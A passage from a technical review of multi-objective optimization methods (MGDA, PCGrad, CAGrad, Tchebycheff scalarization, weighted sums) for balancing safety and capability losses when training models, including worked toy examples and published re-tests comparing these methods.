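All three endpoints are Pareto optimal. From a = −0.6, b = 2, MGDA ends at a = −0.6 instead, and its two final losses are swapped. The run from a = 0.6 is identical to descent on a fixed weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on safety, though nobody chose that weight and it came from the initial value of a.

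Experiments also show that the stopping point depends on the starting point. Liu and colleagues ran each method from five starting points on a nonconvex problem with two parameters, and MGDA and PCGrad reached different Pareto-stationary points from different starts. In *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning* (2024), each random initialization of MGDA produced one point on the frontier for a problem based on the logistic equation. Kurin and colleagues trained a network to recognize 40 facial attributes. Late in training, the gradient of the summed loss was larger under MGDA than under plain descent on the sum, so MGDA was settling away from the stationary points of the sum.

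The starting point also limits which tradeoffs a developer can reach when fine-tuning a model that is already good. Chen, Saif and colleagues (2024) point out in *FERERO* that a pure descent method such as MGDA cannot reach frontier points where either loss is higher than at its start. For instance, at a = 0.6, b = 0.5, the losses are 0.41 and 2.81. A method that starts there and never raises either loss must finish with a between 0.36 and 0.68 if it reaches the frontier. MGDA with small steps therefore cannot trade a large drop in capability for near-perfect safety, even if the developer would accept that trade.

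### The scale of the losses changes the endpoint

The size of a loss depends partly on arbitrary choices in how the developer writes it. For example, summing the per-token losses of a 300-token response gives a loss 300 times larger than averaging them.

If the capability loss in the two-gradient example is 10 times larger, its gradient becomes (20, 0). MGDA's capability weight drops from 0.4 to about 0.05, and its direction turns to about (0.05, 0.95). Capability loses influence even after allowing for its longer gradient. The plain sum instead turns toward capability, to (19, 1), and now raises the safety loss. CAGrad with c = 0.5 also raises it, but at a rate of 2.3, compared with 9 for the average gradient.

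The endpoints also move apart. In the two-weight model, multiplying the capability loss by 10 shifts MGDA's endpoint from a = 0.6 to about a = 0.96, raising the capability loss from 2.56 to 3.83 in its original units. With the same scaling, descent on the sum ends at a = −0.82, where the capability loss is only 0.03. A developer who scaled up the capability loss to protect capability would therefore succeed with a weighted sum but make capability worse with MGDA.

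The reason is that the shortest mixture gives more weight to the shorter gradient. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) shows how this can cause MGDA to fail on a two-parameter problem. Both losses are zero at (0, 1), but one is zero everywhere on the unit circle. MGDA reached the circle and stalled because the gradient of the loss that was already near zero had almost vanished, so that loss received almost all the weight. Every point on the circle is Pareto stationary, yet (0, 1) dominates all the others. Descent on the equal-weight sum reached (0, 1) in 1,201 steps.

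Scaling each gradient to length 1 before calculating the weights removes the dependence on units. In the two-gradient example, the direction is then about (0.15, 0.35) whether or not the capability loss is multiplied by 10. Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that this treats a nearly solved objective as equally urgent to an unsolved one. Their method divides each gradient by its current loss to calculate the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. It solved the toy problem in 265 steps, compared with 319 for unit-length gradients.

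MGDA can lose its main protection, that a small enough step raises neither loss, if it finds the weights with one set of gradients and takes the step with another. Suppose the capability loss is 10 and the safety loss is 1, with gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). Dividing each gradient by its loss before finding the weights gives 0.90 for capability and 0.10 for safety. Applying those weights to the original gradients gives the direction (1.70, 0.10), and a small descent step along it raises the safety loss.

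### Step size, Adam and minibatch noise

Step size can determine whether the endpoint is dominated or Pareto optimal. In the one-parameter example, PCGrad stops as soon as the two slopes have opposite signs. From x = −1.5 with a step size of 0.01, it stops at x = −0.94, a dominated point. With a step size of 0.15, which is larger than the convergence theorem allows, it steps over the hump and stops at x = 1.29, which is Pareto optimal.

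The convergence proofs above also assume that each step goes exactly against the combined direction. Developers often pass that direction to Adam, an optimizer that divides each entry by a running estimate of its typical size, and Yu and colleagues say that PCGrad works with Adam in this way. But Adam's first step turns every positive entry into approximately 1, so the directions (1, 1), (0.2, 0.6), (1, 2) and (0.25, 0.75) all become approximately (1, 1), and a step against (1, 1) leaves the safety loss unchanged at first order. Later steps depend on the history of gradients, so the methods' updates can differ, but Adam still changes the proportions each method calculated.

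Minibatch noise creates a subtler problem by biasing MGDA's average direction. Suppose the capability gradient is always (2, 0), while the safety gradient is (−1, 2) on half of the minibatches and (−1, 0) on the other half, so it averages (−1, 1). MGDA's direction is (0.62, 0.92) in the first case and zero in the second, because the gradients are then exactly opposite. Its average direction is therefore (0.31, 0.46), whereas the true gradients would give (0.2, 0.6). Measured against the true gradients, the average direction lowers the safety loss at a rate of 0.15 and the capability loss at 0.62, while MGDA without noise would lower both at 0.4. The plain sum of the gradients is unbiased because it still averages (1, 1).

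*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoCo to remove this bias. For each objective, MoCo keeps a running estimate y of the gradient and, after each minibatch gradient h, replaces y with y − β(y − h), where β is a small number. It uses these smoother estimates instead of the raw minibatch gradients to adjust the weights and take the step. An earlier method controlled the bias by using ever larger batches, but MoCo converges to a Pareto-stationary point with batches of constant size, even for nonconvex losses.

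Fernando and colleagues tested the methods from three starting points on a toy problem with noisy gradients. MoCo reached the frontier from all three, while PCGrad and CAGrad each missed it from at least one. Yu and colleagues claim that noise helps PCGrad because minibatch gradients are rarely exactly opposite, so the method is unlikely to get stuck. The toy results complicate this claim, since noise may keep PCGrad from stopping too early without ensuring that it reaches the frontier.

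Guaranteed convergence can also be very slow when training is noisy. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* lists a rate of 1/T^(1/10) for MoCo's squared gap after T steps, so halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many steps. The paper's own method, MoRe, switches to fixed weights when the two minibatch gradients nearly coincide, because MGDA's direction can be especially sensitive to noise there. Its rate is close to 1/T, but only if the batch size grows in proportion to the step number. The total number of examples, N, then grows like T², so the rate per example is closer to 1/√N.

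### Aiming at a chosen point

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a form of MGDA to language models. The paper lists as a disadvantage that MGDA finds a single solution without considering the decision-maker's preferences. Some methods add those preferences explicitly.

Ye and Liu's Pareto navigation gradient descent minimizes a criterion F that the user supplies, such as the distance between the model's losses and a target pair of losses. While the model is far from stationary, the method takes the direction closest to the gradient of F that still lowers every loss at a rate of at least α times the squared gap, where α is a constant. Suppose F is the safety loss and α is 0.5. In the two-gradient example the squared gap is 0.4, so each loss must fall at a rate of at least 0.2. The closest such direction to the safety gradient (−1, 1) is (0.1, 1), which lowers the capability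 loss at a rate of 0.2 and the safety loss at 0.9. Once the squared gap is below a small tolerance, the method follows the gradient of F alone. If the gap grows again, the minimum rate applies again.

For infinitely small steps, Ye and Liu prove that every loss falls until the model first comes within the tolerance. After that, the model stays approximately at least as good, on every loss, as some nearly stationary point. They also bound how quickly progress on F slows to a stop. Unlike MGDA's guarantee, these results involve a criterion the user chose, but they are still local. A nearly stationary point may be dominated, like x = −1 in the one-parameter example, so being at least as good as that point may be a weak guarantee.

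FERERO expresses preferences as constraints on the losses, such as an upper limit on the safety loss. An upper limit usually leaves part of the frontier to choose from, but an equality constraint can single out one point. In the two-weight model, requiring the capability loss to be four times the safety loss leaves only a = 1/3 on the frontier.

FERERO can also relax the rule that no loss may rise, by letting the user specify which combinations of changes count as an improvement. In one experiment, a rise in one loss was acceptable if it was less than half the fall in the other. Relaxing the rule lets training move along the frontier from a starting point close to it, which MGDA cannot do.

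FERERO's guarantee covers the constraints as well as stationarity. A single measure tracks how far training is from satisfying both, and its average over T steps shrinks like 1/T, apart from any error in solving for the update direction. This result requires exact gradients and assumptions about smoothness and the size of the weights. It gives a developer some assurance that the preference will hold at the end of training, which Pareto stationarity alone does not provide. It does not ensure that the final model is globally optimal among those that satisfy the constraints.

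### The cost of separate gradients

Descent on a weighted sum needs only the gradient of the sum, which one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) can compute. Gradient surgery needs a gradient for each objective. Sener and Koltun note that this roughly multiplies training time by the number of objectives when they all use the same inputs. They avoid most of the extra time by calculating the weights from gradients with respect to the network's internal representation of the data, which takes a single backward pass. Their shortcut is for networks in which the objectives share a representation but have separate output parts, whereas a language model typically uses the same output layer for safety and capability data.

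For two objectives with separate data, the extra computation may be small, because each example needs a backward pass under either approach. Memory is harder to save, because one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and MoCo must also store a running estimate of the same size for each objective. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) calls MGDA computationally prohibitive because the computation grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of objectives. With two objectives, though, that square is only four, so the number of parameters dominates.

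With many objectives, these methods can take much longer to train than the plain sum. In the experiment on 40 facial attributes, Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad roughly 35 times slower than the sum, while MGDA, using gradients of the internal representation, took at most 2.4 times as long. When they trained one network on 50 simulated robot tasks, the sum took about 15 hours, and PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week. A developer could train with the sum eleven times in a week, using different weights each time.

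## Can a weighted sum reach every point on the frontier?

Training on the weighted sum eleven times, with different weights each time, helps only if some weights produce the model the developer wants. Whether such weights exist depends on the shape of the frontier.

### Two classical facts

A model that minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, with every weight above zero, is Pareto optimal. If another model dominated it, that model would have a lower loss on at least one objective and no higher loss on the rest. Its weighted sum would then be lower, so the first model would not be the minimizer. If some weights are zero, the minimizer is still weakly Pareto optimal, but it may not be Pareto optimal.

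Conversely, if the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum with non-negative weights. In the two-weight model, with weight w on safety and 1 − w on capability, the minimum is at a = 2w − 1, b = 0. As w goes from 0 to 1, a goes from −1 to 1 and covers every Pareto-optimal setting. At each end, one of the weights is zero, so the theorem would be false if it required all weights to be positive.

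Convexity is sufficient for weighted sums to reach every point on the frontier, but it isn't necessary. In the one-parameter example, the capability loss has a hump, so it isn't convex, yet every frontier point, from x = 1 to x = 2, is a global minimum of some weighted sum. Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yildirim (2026), in *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization*, note that weighted sums generally miss some points when the problem isn't convex, and they treat when the sums still reach every point as a research question.

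Both facts are about global minima, which descent on a weighted sum can miss, as it did from some starting points in the one-parameter example.

### Why weights miss a dent

Each attainable model can be plotted as a point, with safety loss on the horizontal axis and capability loss on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose tilt depends on the weights. Minimizing the sum slides this line toward the lower left until it only just touches the attainable set. If the frontier bulges toward the lower left everywhere, the line can touch each frontier point in turn as the weights change. But when the frontier has a dent, the line touches it on either side of the dent and misses the points between, whatever the weights.

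Changing the units of the losses can create a dent in the frontier. Suppose each loss L in the two-weight model is replaced with 1 − e^(−L). The new loss rises whenever the old one does, so the Pareto-optimal settings are still b = 0 with a between −1 and 1. But the minimum of any weighted sum is now within about 0.04 of a = −1 or a = 1. With equal weights, the sum of the new losses is 1.26 at a = 0 and 0.98 at a = 0.96. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, so it can also settle between about 0.71 and 0.96 from a = 0, but no closer.

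This change of units is realistic. If L is the negative log probability of the desired response, as in supervised fine-tuning, then 1 − e^(−L) is the probability of not giving that response. In this example, weighted sums reach the whole frontier when they use log losses but miss most of it when they use failure rates.

### Three models and a different rule

Suppose a developer can choose between only three models, with scores out of 10.

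| Model | Safety | Capability | Weighted score, with weight w on safety | Larger shortfall from (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 10 |
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 10w | 10 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

All three models are Pareto optimal, but no weights select the middle one. The other two have weighted sums of 10w and 10(1 − w), and for any w at least one of these is 5 or more, which exceeds the middle model's sum. A developer would select the middle model by instead minimizing the larger of the two shortfalls from a perfect (10, 10).

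Minimizing the largest shortfall is a case of Tchebycheff scalarization. For two losses f₁ and f₂, it minimizes

max{λ₁(f₁ − z₁), λ₂(f₂ − z₂)}

where z₁ and z₂ are ideal values of the losses and λ₁ and λ₂ are preference weights. On the plot of losses, a square corner replaces the straight line, and a corner can fit into a dent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, restate a 1983 theorem that a model is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimizes this expression for some choice of weights. If the minimizer is unique, it is fully Pareto optimal.

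The weights also have a more direct meaning than in a sum because, under mild conditions, the weighted shortfalls are equal at the optimum. In the original two-weight model, with ideal losses of zero, weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on capability therefore give a capability loss four times the safety loss, at a = 1/3. The same weights in a sum give a = 0.6, where the capability loss is 16 times the safety loss.

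The drawback is that the maximum has a kink where the two weighted shortfalls are equal, which is usually where the optimum lies. Gradient steps jump back and forth across the kink. For convex losses, Lin and colleagues put the number of steps needed for an error of ε at the order of 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for a smooth function. They smooth the kink by minimizing

μ log(e^(λ₁(f₁ − z₁)/μ) + e^(λ₂(f₂ − z₂)/μ))

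which exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.69μ. A small μ approximates the maximum closely, and, as *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, a very large μ brings back the weighted sum. In the three-model example with equal weights of 0.5, μ = 1 gives the middle model 3.69 and the other two 5.01, so the middle model wins. At μ = 10 it loses, by 9.93 to 9.74.

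In reinforcement-learning tests with strongly non-convex frontiers, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found the smooth version the most robust of several scalarizations. The experimenters had to estimate the ideal values during training. Like the theorems about weighted sums, the theorem concerns global minima, which gradient descent may not find for a neural network.

### Is an average good enough for safety?

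A developer could also flip a coin to decide whether each request goes to the capable model or the cautious one. The average scores would be (5, 5), better than the middle model on both. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes this remedy for dented frontiers. A network that acts as one model with probability t and as another with probability 1 − t has an expected loss of t times the first model's loss plus (1 − t) times the second's. Such mixtures fill every dent with a straight edge, so weighted sums can reach the whole frontier of average scores.

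Whether the average is acceptable depends on what the safety score counts. If it counts small, separate harms, such as mildly rude replies, halving their number is a real improvement. But suppose a score of 0 means complying with every dangerous request. Someone who sends the same request five times then has a 97% chance of reaching the capable model at least once. A middle model that reliably refuses the worst 40% of requests would be safer against that person, despite its lower average. If it instead refused each request at random with a probability of 40%, repeated attempts would soon succeed, so it would be no safer.

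*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a related objection to expected scores in general. It argues that methods should compare whole distributions of outcomes, and gives autonomous driving as a case where this matters. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to the weighted sum itself, because a high enough utility score can offset a severe safety violation. It recommends constraints or strict priorities where a safety requirement is not negotiable. Requiring every model in use to score at least 4 on safety would rule out the coin flip and leave the middle model as the most capable choice.

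### When tasks compete for a small network

Hu and colleagues show how dents can arise from a network's structure. They study a linear network trained with squared error on k prediction tasks that share the same inputs. A shared layer computes q features of each input, and each task has its own output weights, or head, that turn the features into a prediction. If q is at least k, every task can reach its best linear prediction at once, so the frontier is a single point. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for features. The proofs cover the two extremes of this second case, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

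With q = 1, let s be the values of the single feature on the training examples, scaled to length 1, and let yᵢ be the best linear predictions for task i. Using the feature reduces that task's squared error by (yᵢ·s)² compared with predicting zero. As s varies, the inner products yᵢ·s trace the surface of an ellipsoid. Squaring them removes their signs, which folds the parts of the ellipsoid with different signs over one another. The attainable set is therefore a union of 2^(k−1) surfaces, or four for three tasks. Where two surfaces cross, they can form a valley. A plane touching the attainable set at the crossing would have to match the slopes of both surfaces, which is impossible if the slopes differ. Hu and colleagues call this difference "gradient disagreement".

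With three tasks, a weighted sum can miss a Pareto-optimal feature. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ each have length 1 and every pair has an inner product of −0.2. One Pareto-optimal feature is balanced and reduces each task's error by 0.36, for a total of 1.08. Another reduces the three errors by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 1.2, so equal weights favor it over the balanced one. No other weights select the balanced feature either, because for any weights that add up to 1, some feature achieves a weighted average reduction of at least 0.4, and the balanced feature achieves only 0.36.

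For q = 1, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole frontier if we can reverse the signs of some of the yᵢ so that no pair has a negative inner product. Under some technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. For q = k − 1, there is a similar condition on the inverse of the matrix of inner products. Such conditions become very unlikely to hold as tasks are added. If the yᵢ are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric about zero, the probability that the q = 1 condition holds falls like 2^(−ck²) for some constant c > 0.

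With two tasks, however, the condition always holds, because if the inner product is negative we can reverse one sign. So in this setting a weighted sum of one safety loss and one capability loss reaches the whole frontier. The negative result applies to three or more objectives, for example if a developer separates coding from mathematics, or refusals from honesty. Since the proofs cover only linear networks, we can't conclude from them whether a weighted sum of two objectives reaches the whole frontier in a language model.

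Hu and colleagues also remark that a wide enough network has no tradeoff between training losses. They prove that a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of nk units can exactly fit n training examples for each of k tasks. All the training losses are then zero at once, and minimizing their weighted sum reaches this point for any positive weights. The construction gives each task its own head, though, so it doesn't resolve the conflict when a language model's training data contain both a refusal and a full answer to the same request.

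### Why reinforcement learning can fill the dents

A result about reinforcement learning is much more favorable to weighted sums. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) studies an agent with finitely many states and actions, whose policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The paper proves that the set of attainable expected scores is convex, so every frontier point is optimal for some non-negative weighted sum of the rewards. Researchers had long believed that this set had an irregular shape.

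One of their proofs uses the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected total of any reward is a weighted sum of these counts. For any two policies, there is a single policy whose counts are the average of theirs, so its scores are also the average of theirs. In effect, the randomness in the agent's choices replaces the coin flip. If the three models in the earlier example were three actions in a one-step problem, a policy that picked the capable and cautious actions equally often would score (5, 5), and the middle action would no longer be on the frontier.

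The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but adjusting them may not let us choose a particular point on the frontier. In the one-step problem, any safety weight above 0.5 always selects the cautious action, and any weight below 0.5 always selects the capable one. At exactly 0.5, all mixtures of the two are tied. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to deterministic policies at the corners of the attainable set, although most frontier points require randomness.

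They fix this by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, such as α times the entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With α = 1 in the one-step problem, increasing the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of the cautious action from 42% to 79%. The agent also sometimes takes the middle action, so its average scores fall slightly short of the true frontier. On four simulated robot tasks, their algorithm learned faster and more stably than earlier methods based on weighted sums. However, on the one task where Lu and colleagues varied α, too large a value lowered the final performance. Subtracting the KL penalty in RLHF also adds a strongly concave function of the policy's probabilities to the reward, so it should smooth the response to the weights similarly.

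The convexity result assumes that policies can be random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which weighted sums miss some of the Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, while Tchebycheff scalarization covers both deterministic and stochastic ones. A language model that always outputs its most likely next token is deterministic, so developers who deploy one this way cannot rely on the convexity result.

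It also assumes that every policy is available. A network may have weights that produce each of two good policies but none that produce their mixture. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on language-model alignment, describes the assumption that a model can represent all such mixtures as "an idealization for any single parameterization". A large network can probably approximate many of them, which would make the dents shallower, but training may still not find them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) states that descent on weighted sums tends to end in local optima when neural networks represent the policy.

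### A "geometric gap" between helpfulness and harmlessness

Evidence from language models suggests that weighted sums miss useful tradeoffs in practice. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines models that take the user's preferred balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as an input. It reports two recurring failures: a "geometric gap", in which weighted sums cannot recover dented regions of the tradeoff, and an "optimization gap", in which conflicting gradients fragment the model's behavior across preferences. Fixing only one was not enough in the setting studied, so the paper evaluates a method that combines meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt readily to new tasks, with a scalarization suited to dented frontiers.

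It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a weighted sum missed a point because of the frontier's shape or because of poor optimization. Suppose a sweep of weights produces models at (2, 9) and (9, 2), and another method produces one at (5, 5). The new model lies below the straight line between the other two, so no weights would select it from these three. But a longer or better weighted-sum run might reach (6, 6), which would mean the original sweep was poorly optimized. Lu and colleagues' theorem makes this explanation more plausible for expected rewards, since the frontier over all random policies has no dents. A gap caused by the frontier's shape would have to come from the limits of the network or from scores that are not simple averages.

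*One Model, Many Goals*, also from ICLR 2026, introduces MERIDIAN, which combines meta-learning with smoothed Tchebycheff scalarization and covers the frontier more densely. Because MERIDIAN changes both the training procedure and the scalarization, the denser coverage alone does not show that the frontier has dents.

### Does gradient surgery reach the dent?

MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad may also miss a point that weighted sums certainly miss. The two-weight model with the losses 1 − e^(−L) has a deep dent in its frontier around a = 0. From a = 0, b = 2, MGDA and PCGrad both go straight to a = 0, b = 0, in the middle of the dent. From a = 2, b = 0, they both stop at about a = 1, where the safety loss is 0 and the capability loss is 0.98. They don't continue into the dent because that would raise the safety loss.

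CAGrad with c below 1 can end only at a stationary point of the average loss, which in this example means a = 0 or about a = ±0.96, all with b = 0. Along the frontier, the average loss has a local maximum at a = 0, so any small displacement from that point sends both CAGrad and ordinary gradient descent on the average loss toward one end of the frontier. Tchebycheff scalarization with equal weights and ideal losses of zero has its minimum at a = 0, wherever training starts.

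In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, MGDA reached points that weighted sums missed. The task was to predict the torques of three robot arm joints using a linear network with one shared feature, and the data did not satisfy the condition for full exploration. They trained 100,000 models on randomly weighted sums of the losses, and the results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the frontier. MGDA and a version by Sener and Koltun that needs less computation both ended near the center, with more balanced errors, and other random initializations gave consistent results. Hu and colleagues did not test PCGrad or CAGrad. They don't endorse a particular method and suspect that no single algorithm overcomes the limits of weighted sums on every problem.

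## Do gradient-surgery methods beat a tuned weighted sum?

Hu and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, in which MGDA reached points that weighted sums missed, used a linear network with one shared feature. Deep networks are much less restricted, so we need experiments on them to tell whether gradient surgery helps. The paper that adapted MGDA to deep networks and the one that introduced PCGrad both reported large gains over training on a sum of the losses. Re-tests from 2022 and 2023 found that these gains mostly vanish in supervised learning when experimenters tune the sum as carefully as the other methods. A 2025 comparison found largely the same, but the evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed.

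Whether gradient surgery wins depends largely on which sum it is compared with. A plain sum gives every loss a weight of 1. A tuned weighted sum is the best of several runs with different weights, and it is much harder to beat.

### What the first papers reported

Sener and Koltun tested MGDA on three image problems. In MultiMNIST, each image contains two overlapping handwritten digits, and the network must read both. MGDA read 97.3% of the left digits and 95.9% of the right ones, compared with 96.5% and 95.0% for the plain sum, and no weighting in a grid search matched it. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, MGDA scored 66.6 at segmentation (labeling each pixel by type of object), compared with 54.6 for the plain sum. On CelebA, the dataset of faces with 40 attributes, MGDA cut the average error from 9.62% to 8.25%. Sener and Koltun skipped the grid search on CelebA because they considered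 it infeasible for 40 tasks.

PCGrad's most striking result was on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad learned all the tasks in a ten-task set and about 70% of those in a fifty-task set. A single network trained on all the tasks without PCGrad learned fewer than half in either set. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, PCGrad combined with an existing architecture had the best score on eight of nine measures, but they took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. On CelebA, they compared PCGrad only with MGDA. PCGrad's error was 8.69% and MGDA's was 8.95%.

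### A re-test on translation

The most detailed re-test is *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022). Its main experiments trained each model to translate English into both French (about 41 million training examples) and one other language, which was Chinese (26 million), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (0.6 million). Xin and colleagues chose a small model, with 120 million parameters, so that the languages would compete harder for its capacity, which should have favored gradient surgery.

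They implemented the weighted sum by sampling, so a weight of 0.3 on French means that 30% of the training examples are French. The French rate ran from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, with six learning rates at each, which makes 54 models per language pair. The rival methods were MGDA, PCGrad and three others:

- GradNorm adjusts the weights to balance the lengths of the gradients.
- IMTL looks for a step that makes the same angle with every gradient.
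- Random loss weighting draws new weights at every step.

The gradient-surgery methods all used the same batch size, number of steps and six learning rates as the weighted sum. The weighted sum had more runs overall only because it was run at different weightings to trace the tradeoff curve. At any one weighting, it had no more runs than PCGrad had in total.

For French with Chinese and French with German, every method's results fell on the curve traced by the weighted sum. Xin and colleagues also recorded the weights that PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL assigned during training. In most runs the weights barely changed, so those runs were close to ordinary training on a fixed weighted sum.

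For Romanian and French, the training losses again formed a tradeoff curve, with each method somewhere along it. More surprisingly, there was no tradeoff on test data, because some models were the best at both languages. Only the weighted sum produced these models, with weights near 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French. The other methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse.

The likely reason is overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. If the batch size of 1,024 counts sentence pairs, a full-length run with equal sampling would go through the Romanian data about 330 times and the French data about five times. A convergence guarantee could not have revealed this problem because it concerns the training losses, where the worse models looked like reasonable compromises.

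Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues instead used the extra time to train a model four times as deep on a weighted sum. It ran at 5.5 steps per second, and its whole tradeoff curve was better than the small model's.

### How a weak baseline can create a gain

Xin and colleagues suspect that the earlier papers found gains because experimenters often tuned the baselines too little. They measured how much difference tuning makes.

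Researchers often try three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches, starting from 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.009, and recorded the best result from each. The standard deviation of these results was six to seven times that from repeating the best learning rate with different random seeds. A gain reported with a small spread across seeds may therefore still come from a lucky choice of learning rates.

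Published comparisons can be unreliable, as the results on CelebA show. The table gives average errors that Xin and colleagues measured themselves or collected from earlier papers, including those that introduced the surgery methods IMTL and GradDrop.

| Source of the result | Sum of losses (% error) | MGDA (% error) | PCGrad (% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95 | 8.69 |
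| GradDrop paper | 8.71 | 10.82 | 8.72 |
| IMTL paper | 9.99 | 9.96 | 10.01 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, validation data | 8.73 | 9.24 | 8.89 |
| Xin and colleagues, test data | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |

MGDA's error ranges from 8.25% to 10.82%, and this 2.57-point spread is larger than the 1.37-point gain that Sener and Koltun reported for it. Many of the published errors resemble those that Xin and colleagues got on validation data. Validation scores tend to be too good because experimenters choose the settings and stopping point that make them look best. In Xin and colleagues' runs, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters affected the error far more than changing the method.

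On Cityscapes, they trained a network to segment each scene and estimate its depth. Weighted sums formed the frontier on the test data, and the other methods fell well short of it. The segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the models on the frontier gave segmentation a weight below 0.2, so an equally weighted sum would have been a poor baseline.

The choice of score can also decide which method wins. In the French and Chinese experiment, MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the final score, but lost to both when the languages counted equally, because the three methods had stopped at different points on the same tradeoff curve. None of them beat a well-chosen sampling rate under any weighting of the languages. A paper that ranks methods by a single average of safety and capability could likewise favor one method only because of how it weights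 the two.

### A plain sum with ordinary regularization

Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 without tuning the weights. They gave every loss a weight of 1 and used standard regularization to reduce overfitting. Their techniques were dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, a penalty on large parameters, and early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on validation data.

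On MultiMNIST, CelebA and Cityscapes, none of MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL, GradDrop and random loss weighting clearly beat the plain sum. The MultiMNIST result, from ten runs of each method, conflicts with Sener and Koltun's finding that no weighting could match MGDA. The CelebA comparison used only three runs of each method, so it could have missed a small difference. But Kurin and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for every method on CelebA, so the plain sum had no special advantage.

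They suggest that gradient surgery often works as regularization. Without explicit regularization on CelebA, the plain sum overfitted early, while the surgery methods overfitted later, much as the sum did with a penalty on large parameters. Stopping the plain sum's training early was enough to match the surgery methods. Even without regularization, the sum and most of the other methods brought every training loss close to its minimum, so the network could fit its data despite any conflict between the tasks, and the harder problem was doing well on new faces.

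Surgery could have this effect in at least two ways. First, MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall, which resembles early stopping. If this explains the effect, the additional Pareto-stationary points help because they leave training unfinished, whether or not they balance the tasks. Second, PCGrad projects the gradients in a random order, which adds noise when there are more than two tasks. This source of noise is absent with one safety loss and one capability loss.

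GradDrop allowed a more direct test of whether removing conflict matters. It randomly sets gradient entries to zero, with probabilities that depend on whether the tasks' gradients have the same sign at each entry. Kurin and colleagues replaced this rule with one that ignored the signs, and the CelebA results were nearly the same. They still describe regularization as only a partial explanation of their findings.

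### Where the two re-tests disagree

Xin et al. and Kurin et al. agree that gradient surgery brought no reliable gain in supervised learning, but they disagree about whether equal weights are good enough. The disagreement is clearest on Cityscapes, where both teams saw the same tenfold difference between the losses. Kurin et al. found that equal weights matched every other method, while Xin et al. found that careful balancing was crucial.

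Part of the discrepancy may come from how the teams selected models. Kurin and colleagues allowed the score for each Cityscapes measure to come from a different version of the network in the same training run. The best segmentation and depth scores could therefore come from different versions, which hides some of the tradeoff within a single network. They point out that this was a consistent way to compare optimizers, but a developer who releases one language model needs its safety and capability scores to come from the same version.

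The teams also explain their results differently. Regularization should help most when data are scarce, but the surgery methods did worst on Romanian, which had little data. Xin and colleagues conclude that these methods may not regularize effectively. Kurin and colleagues reply that Xin's results support the link with regularization, since they show that tuning the weights improves performance on new data. The two findings may be compatible, because a method could reduce overfitting on average and still train too much on the one task with little data.

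For safety training, Xin and colleagues' approach is more useful. Kurin and colleagues mostly judged methods by average performance or by each task's best score, and equal weights can do well on both. A developer who wants a particular balance between safety and capability needs to choose among points on the tradeoff curve, and a single run with equal weights produces only one.

### What does it cost to search for weights?

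The best argument for gradient surgery is that it might find a good compromise in one run, while tuning a weighted sum takes many. If a developer fixes the first weight and tries every combination of five values for the others, two objectives need 5 runs, three need 25, and eight need 78,125. Xin and colleagues themselves call their grid search "computationally prohibitive" and recommend research into searches that need less compute.

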